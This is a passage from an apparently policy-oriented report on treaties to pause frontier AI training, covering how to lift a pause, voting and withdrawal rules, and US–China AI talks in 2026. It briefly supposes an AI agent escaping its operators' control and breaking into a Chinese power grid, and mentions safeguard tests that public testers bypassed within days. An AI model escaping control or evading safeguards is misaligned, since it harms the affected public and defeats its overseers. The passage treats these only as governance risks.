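The follower would be easier to persuade if the two powers built superintelligence together and split the gains equally. At a risk of 0.2 percent, each would get about 58 points, slightly more than it would get from the pause.

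### Stopping only when a model looks dangerous

Governments could also pause only when somebody finds a dangerous model, and resume once the danger has passed. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that works this way. Scholefield and Barten belong to a nonprofit that first proposed the idea in Time magazine, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*.

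Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under supervision. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and revise it. They or other public bodies would examine each large model periodically during development, with access to its internal workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the member states would have to make the developer stop. The rules would ideally cover military models too. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would exempt a joint international laboratory, but Scholefield and colleagues would not.

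A government that thinks AI is safe could accept this more easily than an immediate halt, since it would expect few interruptions. But how often the institutes stopped a model would depend on who had the burden of proof, and the proposal gives two versions. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, yet states have to act only if the institutes determine that it does. With today's tests, the institutes could not reach either conclusion about many models. Scholefield and colleagues themselves cite the British institute's warning that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty might halt most frontier training if developers had to prove safety, but very little if the institutes had to prove danger.

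The institutes could ask a developer for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a set level. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. AI developers have no accepted way to calculate a comparable figure.

The proposal also leaves open how the institutes would settle disagreements. Suppose each of five institutes misses a dangerous model 20 percent of the time and wrongly flags a safe one as dangerous 10 percent of the time. If any one institute can order a halt, only about three dangerous models in 10,000 get through, but the institutes also stop 41 percent of the safe ones. If three of the five have to agree, they stop fewer than 1 percent of safe models but miss about 6 percent of dangerous ones. Real institutes would do worse because they would use similar tests and tend to miss the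 same dangers.

For security reasons, an institute might get deep access only to models from its own country. China would then have to trust an American institute's verdict on American models, and vice versa. In his article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Amir calls this kind of conditional slowdown the strongest version of the pause idea, but rejects it for the same reason as an outright freeze. Scher and colleagues object instead that if developers stop only after training a dangerous model, governments must control everyone who could run it, which is harder than preventing the training.

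### How eight earlier treaties ended or lasted

Finke looked at eight arms control and environmental agreements to see how their drafters had planned for the end.

| Agreement | Planned duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | Ended after Japan gave notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later indefinite | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
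| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Nobody left, but Russia's president admitted a violation |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) and its Montreal Protocol | No end date | Nobody left |
| START, on long-range nuclear weapons (1991) | 15 years | Later treaties replaced it, and the last has expired |
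| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | No end date | The United States left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Nobody left, but no nuclear power joined |

The eight treaties set an end date or let a state withdraw, often because of "extraordinary events", but none defines a goal that would end the treaty once it was met. That makes sense for nuclear or biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe. Most supporters of an AI pause expect AI to become safe eventually, so their negotiators will find little in these treaties to copy when deciding how a pause should end.

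Each country left because it wanted to build what its treaty restricted: Japan wanted more warships, the United States wanted missile defenses, and North Korea wanted nuclear weapons. A major power impatient to resume AI training would have the same motive to leave a pause treaty.

### Choosing the condition that lifts the limits

A relaxation condition is a condition that loosens the limits on AI once the parties meet it. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. In order of importance, they are:

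- accuracy: whether meeting the condition really means that the risk has fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper
- sovereignty: how much freedom each state keeps to change its mind
- verifiability: whether every party can tell that the condition has been met
- precedent: whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it. By Finke's reasoning, governments that fear AI less would care more about sovereignty and might well put it first.

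| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | Medium | High | High |
| AI causes no incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety research and other preparations advance far enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but reaching it would not make AI safer, and developers who expected the pause to expire could spend its last year preparing to train. A period without incidents would be weak evidence that ending the pause was safe, since the models in use during a pause might behave well while stronger ones would not. A party that wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident on purpose. If ending the pause required a joint project that included a particular state, that state could prolong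 the pause by refusing to join.

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for ending a pause, but somebody has to define it. One option is a council of experts that estimates the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might reject its answer because they worry more about unemployment than extinction, or want more or less caution than the experts do.

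The experts could instead judge whether researchers had solved specific technical problems. Developers might have to prove mathematically that a system cannot produce harmful output, explain its behavior through a complete list of the concepts it uses, or show that its safeguards withstand attack. In Finke's example of how a safeguard test could mislead, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get past one system's safeguards, and none got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A pause that depended on the original test would have ended too early.

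Finke would therefore set the limits on AI at once and give the parties up to five years to agree on conditions for loosening them. His model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states mainly to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. A new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

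A five-year limit would reassure a government that feared a permanent halt. But if an extension needs everyone's consent, a member that wanted to race could reject every proposal and wait for the pause to expire. Smaller members could also demand something in exchange for their votes in the fifth year, as they could before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended in 1995. Five years may also be too short. Scher and colleagues think a pause of that length could reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough.

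### Four months' notice or twelve

A member might want to leave before the others agree to end the pause. Finke bases his notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data center. Construction might take only four months. If members had to give a year's notice, that country could train for about eight months before they could lawfully respond. A four-month notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

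MIRI's draft, which allows 12 months for disarming a departing state, rests on the argument that a coalition in control of advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could keep outsiders from catching up. Finke instead assumes that members can't reliably prevent outsiders from catching up or predict when they might. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

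His four months make sense if the ceiling is near the frontier, where a training run needs an enormous data center. They would help much less with MIRI's far lower ceiling, which an outsider could exceed quickly with a much smaller cluster. Members would then have to rely on keeping chips from outsiders, however quickly they could leave the treaty.

### A one-month pause and a convention

A pause that ended automatically after a month would avoid most of these difficulties. William MacAskill of Forethought proposed one in January 2026. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier development for a month at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress. A panel of experts, guided by AI tests, investment figures and economic data, would decide when it had begun.

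During the month, the United States would hold a convention to draft treaties on further AI development and on problems that faster progress would create, such as new weapons, competition for resources in space, threats to democracy and the rights of digital beings. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal AI models. MacAskill compares this to the founding of the United Nations, when membership was partly a reward for joining the alliance against Germany and Japan.

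A country without frontier AI would have nothing to pause, so it would give up almost nothing for its seat. It would also have little to bargain with. Delegates could give their views, but MacAskill expects the United States would probably make the final decisions.

A one-month pause would use up between a seventh and a third of an American lead of three to seven months. MacAskill thinks the United States would face less risk of theft, supply cutoffs or a preemptive attack in return. Rivals might still use the month to steal models. MacAskill also suggests that AI researchers could together refuse to keep working if the government broke its promise.

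A month is very little time to write treaties. Members of the World Health Organization have spent more than a year on a single annex to their pandemic agreement. MacAskill expects governments to do much of the work beforehand, and the convention could extend the pause if it needed longer. If AI progress accelerated sharply within days, the delegates might arrive too late, and if the panel acted on a false alarm, governments would be less willing to pause again.

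Afterward, the United States might become so powerful that nobody could hold it to the new treaties. MacAskill suggests the convention could guard against this by moving further development into an international project. His plan could get negotiations started, but it would allow hardly any time for safety research unless delegates agreed to a longer pause.

### The argument over an exit plan

The articles of MIRI's open-ended draft contain no test for lifting the halt, but Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in the accompanying discussion. Safety researchers might need a years-long record of success and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored development project, and they could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

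Some critics say that this is not an exit plan. Many of them prefer "Plan A" in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Developers would keep building more capable systems, but slowly and under supervision. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the main reason not to stop completely is that treaties don't last forever. The START treaties fell apart after about thirty years, and if an AI treaty did the same, the race could resume in much worse conditions. According to the summary, a complete stop becomes more attractive if the deal looks stable and if building stronger AI early on would not help with safety.

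Defenders of MIRI's draft reply that it creates a body with the power to change the limits, which it could do once researchers produced convincing safety cases. They think anything more specific would be guesswork, best left to people who will know more. That is a fair reason not to write a technical test today, but it would not satisfy a president who wanted to know how the halt could end. The draft could borrow Finke's solution by setting a deadline for writing the test and listing the risks the test must cover.

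A gradual slowdown could also end badly. In Plan A, software progress pauses from about 2030 while the world's computing power grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times more computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

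MIRI's draft has a milder version of this problem. Chip factories could keep producing under supervision, so many more chips would be available if the halt collapsed after ten years than if it collapsed after two. The ban on research would reduce the danger by leaving fewer new algorithms to run on them. The council could reduce it further by using its power to limit chip production.

### Four rules for lifting a pause

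Even with a clear relaxation condition, somebody has to decide whether the parties have met it. The table compares four possible rules.

| Who must agree | Who could prolong the pause | Who could sell consent | Who would be tempted to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member | Any member | Any member | A leading power that wants to restart |
| The United States and China | Either of them | Whichever is less eager to restart, probably the follower | The more eager power, or members who resent having no say |
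| A supermajority | A large enough minority | Blocs whose votes could decide the result | A major power that wants to restart but loses the vote |
| An expert body | The experts, and indirectly whoever appoints them | Nobody directly, though states could trade appointments | A power that thinks the experts are too cautious |

In Finke's scenario, the members are China and the NATO countries, 33 states in all. If lifting the pause required unanimity and each state had an independent 98 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree is only about 51 percent. Luxembourg could hold out for money, model access or a share in a joint project. It would lose little by waiting, while American companies might lose a great deal.

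Major powers could withdraw from the treaty, which would limit what they would concede to holdouts to end the pause. Suppose a power loses 10 points for each month of delay and another 20 in reputation if it withdraws. With four months' notice, it would offer the holdouts concessions worth at most 60 points in total. With twelve months' notice, the limit would be 140, or higher if it had to surrender its chips on leaving. Small states would therefore have reason to ask for a long notice period, and major powers for a short one.

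Scher and colleagues chose a rule that requires the two leading powers to agree, which lets either the United States or China block a higher ceiling. The veto would be most valuable to whichever country was behind, since it could demand concessions from the leader in return for permission to restart. China might ask for advanced chips or an equal part in a joint project.

India or France could not prolong the pause or obtain concessions in exchange for agreeing to end it. Such countries would do better to negotiate benefits before joining and get a written promise that these would continue after the pause. The rule would also become outdated if a third country caught up with the leading two.

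If lifting the pause required a two-thirds supermajority of Finke's 33 members, 22 votes could lift it and 12 could block it. The NATO countries could end or extend the pause against China's wishes, so China would have no reason to accept one vote per state. Negotiators could require the consent of both the United States and China as well as a supermajority. No small country could then demand concessions on its own, though a group of twelve still could.

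If members voted to restart development, a member that thought this too dangerous would gain little by leaving the treaty, because a catastrophe would reach it anyway. But a power that wanted to restart and was outvoted could gain a lot by leaving. A rule that makes a pause very hard to lift could therefore cause it to collapse.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let the safety institutes decide when to end a pause. Experts have less reason than governments to demand concessions in return for their consent, but governments would fight over who appointed them, and companies would lobby them. The experts might also disagree with one another. Finke thinks a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce many contradictory answers about the risks and how to address them. The organization he proposes would suggest the conditions, but the parties would decide whether to accept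 them, so a state could still demand concessions before agreeing.

Raising the ceiling in steps would make each decision less consequential under any of these rules. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP in tenfold steps would take three decisions, and inspectors could study the models from one step before anyone voted on the next. A holdout could demand less in return for agreeing to each step, though it could make demands three times. The parties would also need a quick way to stop again, since lowering the ceiling would not undo the training of a dangerous model. The 30-day emergency power in MIRI's draft would give governments time to decide what to do about the model.

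## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

A pause can't start until the United States and China agree to one. Their presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, discussed AI at three summits in 2026, and they plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. So far they have agreed to hold regular talks, to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but they have not agreed to any limits on training AI models.

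### Four months to arrange a meeting

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the trip the first by an American president since 2017 and said the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The presidents also agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026).

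The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. China-US Focus recounts that American officials called the talks part of "responsibly managing competition". According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like its earlier climate talks with the United States, while the Americans sent officials from the National Security Council and the State Department to discuss specific risks. Beijing could therefore consider a friendly meeting successful even if it produced no results, while Washington could see the same meeting as a failure.

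This time the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took the lead. He wanted to stop powerful AI models from reaching non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, and said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. Quartz (2026) reported that in July the governments still had not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. China wanted technical exchanges rather than political talks.

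Bessent's aim would hurt China more than the United States, though it sounds like one both governments could share. The best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, including criminals. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Beijing uses open models to court other countries. A rule against spreading powerful models would stop Beijing from doing this but leave American companies free to sell access to their models.

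Officials had some informal contact before the formal talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, met China's science minister at a G20 gathering in North Carolina, where both countries signed principles on emerging technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. The meeting had taken four months to arrange, about as long as some estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the trade talks at some length but covers AI in a single sentence.

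### The calls for a deal in September

By then, some of the people building frontier AI were asking for restraint. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown that month, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back his company's development and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". An Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at risks he considered reckless. One of Anthropic's leading safety researchers put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at 10 percent. In the payoff model, that probability is more than high enough to make a joint pause better than racing alone.

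Altman also called for a deal between the two countries and spoke of a "one-page document". One page has room for a few promises, such as not to let AI launch nuclear weapons or to report a loss of control, but not for the inspection rules that would make a promise to stop training believable. Such rules take up much of MIRI's fifteen articles. A short text could still be a useful beginning if it committed both sides to negotiate the rest by a certain date.

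Few analysts expected even that much. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, published in *Time*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down" but had plenty to talk about. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) added in its subtitle that readers shouldn't count them out either.

### Two official texts from Washington

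Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25, and each government published a list of results afterward. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, each about 45 words long.

| | American text | Chinese text |
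|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning system | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

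The U.S. and Chinese texts match on almost everything except the name of the technology. Trump prefers to call AI of every kind "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also used "AI" when he spoke about the subject in October.

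The American government's use of "super intelligence" to mean AI in general would cause trouble in a treaty. Most pause proposals would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and leave ordinary AI alone. Under the American usage, a ban on "super intelligence" would also cover ordinary AI such as spam filters, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could take place without any discussion of AI far more capable than humans.

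Neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear how serious an incident would have to be for the two sides to use the channel, or what each would have to tell the other.

If an AI agent belonging to an American company escaped its operators' control and broke into the computers of a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might take this for an American attack and retaliate. A message sent through such a channel within hours, admitting the accident and explaining how to shut the agent out, could prevent that. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS) worry about this kind of misreading because the two powers already distrust each other deeply. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Laurie Chen of Reuters that both sides have a motive to make sure they can manage a cross-border crisis.

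But the government that sends a warning decides what to put in it. A government that had lost control of an AI system might not want its rival to know, and one that had attacked deliberately could call the attack an accident. The other side also has to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries promised in Washington to finish a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

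The channel would do little to verify a pause, since no government would use it to report its own secret training run. It might still help after inspectors or spies found something suspicious, because a quick explanation of an unfamiliar data center could stop one side from resuming training over a misunderstanding.

### What Shenzhen added

The leaders met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, China, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

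The exchange of testing methods may matter more for a pause than the incident channel. The two governments cannot agree on how dangerous a model is if each dismisses the other's tests. If American and Chinese laboratories ran the same tests and got the same alarming result, their governments would have common knowledge of the risks, which Abraham and colleagues think cooperation needs. Shared tests could also show that current models are fairly safe, which would weaken the case for a pause.

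Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called on the two countries to address its security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Trump said the same day that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Trump's two statements are consistent if he accepts informal understandings with Xi but rejects rules made by international bodies. A treaty run by the two powers would avoid part of that objection, though it would still constrain American companies.

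The claim that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article is weak evidence because it does not list any guardrails. It also reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain their trade truce, but Reuters reported the next day that this was still to be decided at the Miami meeting. According to BigGo, Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. Given how Trump uses the term, they may simply have discussed AI in general.

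The military understanding is better documented, though the details come from Bessent. After returning to Washington, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new pledge covers much more. However, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. It also covers only the use of AI, so both countries could keep it while continuing to train larger models.

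Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined the other two leaders in Shenzhen for a declaration on peace. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no talks on reducing arsenals. China has always refused three-way talks on reductions because it has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. This is discouraging for a pause, because a government that won't discuss limits on weapons while it is behind could refuse to discuss limits on AI for the same reason.

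### Why the American government won't slow down

When Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Earlier that month he had told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins". Better inspections would not answer this objection, because it isn't mainly about cheating.

Bessent gives a defensive version of the argument, saying that criminals or other attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay ahead. This is a good reason not to fall behind China, but a less convincing one to reject a joint pause, which would also stop Chinese models from improving and would let American companies keep using their present models for defense.

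He also thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making AI chips. An official who expects the American advantage to grow has little reason to freeze it. General Groves took the same position on the atomic bomb. But China's models are only months behind, despite its worse chips. If Bessent is right about the chips and the gap in models doesn't widen, waiting will not improve the American negotiating position.

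### Chips and Chinese distrust

Chinese officials speak more warmly about international rules. In October Wang Yi called for "globally applicable rules and standards" and said AI must remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xi had used similar words in Washington. Both men spoke of developing AI as well as governing it, and neither proposed slowing it. Beijing has described the dialogue with Washington as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

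China's government has an economic reason to keep developing AI. In August 2025 it issued its "Artificial Intelligence Plus" plan, one of several official documents that the National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026) describes as guiding China's key technology sectors. If training halted, companies could still apply existing models, but Chinese developers could not catch up with their American competitors.

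American export controls make such a halt look even less fair in Beijing. The most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies can buy with an American license is Nvidia's H200, one tier below the company's best. The US government takes a share of the proceeds, which NCUSCR calls a "chip tax". On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new limits also cover data centers outside China where Chinese companies had been renting computing power.

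Many Chinese commentators had predicted something like this. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and other commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected more controls and thought these would push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Bessent himself says that Chinese companies are ordering few H200s because they want to build their own chips.

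The commentators' account of American motives is hard to reconcile with Bessent's claim that China is years behind. Each side is telling its public that it is winning. But the commentators were right about the controls, and events in November would have weakened the case of a Chinese official who had argued for trusting Washington.

The chip controls give the United States something valuable to trade in a future treaty. MIRI's draft includes roughly that exchange, combining easier chip sales with strict limits on training. American officials can reasonably argue that selling China better chips before any deal would waste this leverage. But the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, whose output foreign monitors would find much harder to track than Nvidia's sales. Cutting off access to rented computers abroad could also move more Chinese AI work inside China, where outsiders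 can see less of it.

Leverage helps in negotiations only if one side makes an offer. Bessent has presented the agreement on military AI as separate from the competition over technology. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

### Pressure on Washington

Some American politicians want to go much further than Trump. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

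The act would face the usual objection to pausing alone, but it could still help negotiators. A president who already had the legal power to stop American companies could make Beijing a more believable offer, and the bill could show Chinese leaders that some American politicians take the danger seriously.

Republicans lost control of Congress in the November elections, which may make some limits on AI more likely. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority when the new Congress meets in January. But Trump can veto a bill, and the Democrats who favor regulating AI may not favor a deal with Xi. Charles Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the three-way Shenzhen summit "a historic embarrassment". A pause treaty would need the votes of some senators who distrust China and others who distrust regulation.

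The White House has chosen to rely on voluntary commitments from companies. On September 29, four days after Xi's visit ended, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The White House wants minimum standards for the companies' internal controls a month after that.

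These measures do not cap training. Auditors who learned to check a company's safety controls might later be able to check its training runs, so the accord could build some of the skills a treaty would need. The administration could also use the accord to argue that binding limits are unnecessary.

Companies that want to slow down together also have a legal problem. On September 18, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

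Whatever the court decides, the suit gives companies a reason to be careful about what they say to one another. It also strengthens the case for a government agreement, because companies would not need to make a private bargain if a law required them all to stop training.

### The debate in China

Outsiders know much less about Chinese politics on this subject. China has no opposition party that could introduce a rival bill, and its state media largely reflect what the leadership wants people to hear. The published debate is mostly among scholars, who tend to recommend more contact with the United States.

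After the Beijing summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and welcomed a more pragmatic framework for discussing it. Researchers at Tsinghua see dangers that would threaten both countries whoever won the AI race, such as small groups using AI to make biological weapons. Tsinghua CISS also wants scholars and retired officers from both countries to keep meeting unofficially, so that experts can agree on risks before governments negotiate over them.

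These arguments favor talks but do not amount to support for a halt, and it is unclear how much influence the scholars have on Xi. The arguments do suggest that if the Chinese government decided to negotiate limits, it would have experts who had already thought about the dangers.

### A first step or a substitute for limits

Analysts disagree about where the talks are heading. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Chen that a channel for sharing observations and monitoring incidents would be an important starting point, even if early results were limited. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in Washington, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reported that some analysts considered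 the AI channel the summit's most important result, ahead of the tariff truce.

Plans for a pause lend this hopeful reading some support. The incident channel resembles the secure lines between officials in the gradual route that Scher and colleagues outlined. But the two governments have not announced the route's earlier or later steps, which include advance notice of large training runs.

Skeptics think the talks could easily stop there. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that leaders can endorse a dialogue but need agencies to evaluate models, define thresholds, balance economic and security interests, and authorize the next step. Without those agencies, it warns, the result is "a channel rather than a process". This is a serious problem for talks led by a Treasury secretary and a vice-premier who also have to settle tariffs and farm purchases.

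The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the Beijing summit that the strategic competition had not changed, and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving them. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have declared how much AI matters to them in global competition. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* adds that China wants to build its own alternative institutions for governing AI.

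Some people compare the AI channel to the nuclear hotline, whose history supports both readings. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But fear after the Cuban missile crisis led to both, so the hotline probably didn't cause the treaty. The two powers did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If an AI channel took nine years to lead to limits on training, those limits would probably come too late to matter.

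It is also hard to infer much from the agreements of 2026 because they require so little of governments. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a government is seriously worried about superintelligence. If a worried government would agree to an incident channel 95 percent of the time and an unworried one 80 percent of the time, its agreement raises that estimate only to about 34 percent. If the government instead agreed to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centers, which a worried one might do 60 percent of the time and an unworried one 10 percent, the estimate would rise to 72 percent.

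A less demanding test would be whether the two governments agree to give each other advance notice of large training runs. This would not stop any run, but each government would have to reveal plans it now keeps private, and each could compare the other's notices with what its own satellites and spies had found. Such an agreement would be much better evidence of movement toward limits than another promise to keep talking.

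The Miami meeting could produce such a step, but as of early December there is little sign of one. Bessent says he approaches it with "a very realistic point of view", and the main unfinished business from Shenzhen is tariff cuts and the trade truce. The leaders will meet at a G20 summit whose agenda the United States had already stripped of much of its substance by July, according to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they have also agreed to draw up an action plan for their "strategic stability". That plan would be an obvious place for either government to propose notice of training runs.

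## Bargaining over deployment between democratic and authoritarian states

The pledge on military AI that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen concerns deployment, the use of existing models. A pause on training would leave nearly every other question about deployment open. Under MIRI's draft, for example, an army could keep using today's models to choose targets, a security service could use them to read private messages, and a company could sell them to foreign police forces.

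A pause might even increase such uses. Companies that could no longer train large models would have spare chips and would look for customers who wanted to run existing models on them. Governments that couldn't build better models would seek an advantage by using current ones more widely.

Many of these uses need little computing power. If a small model costs ten cents per million tokens (word fragments) to run, a censor could check a billion messages a day, each about 50 tokens long, for about $5,000 a day. A limit on new training would not prevent this, because models good enough for the job are already available to download.

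Inspections could also expose how a state deploys its AI. To confirm that a data center isn't training a forbidden model, inspectors may need to see a sample of its computations, and the sample might include a war plan or the names of people under surveillance. Negotiators would have to settle what inspectors could look at and whether they could report abuses unrelated to training.

### What governments have put in writing

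Democratic governments already have a treaty on AI and human rights, but it leaves out the hardest cases. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether any uses call for a moratorium or a ban. They need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions, and the convention does not cover national defense.

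The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, according to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the first, by the EU, in May. In October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed no others, although 20 countries had signed, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members.

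The convention also lets each party decide whether to apply its rules to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way. Norway chose to apply the rules, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU said it would apply the rules through its AI Act. That law bans practices such as scoring people on their social behavior, but it also exempts systems that governments use only for military or national security purposes.

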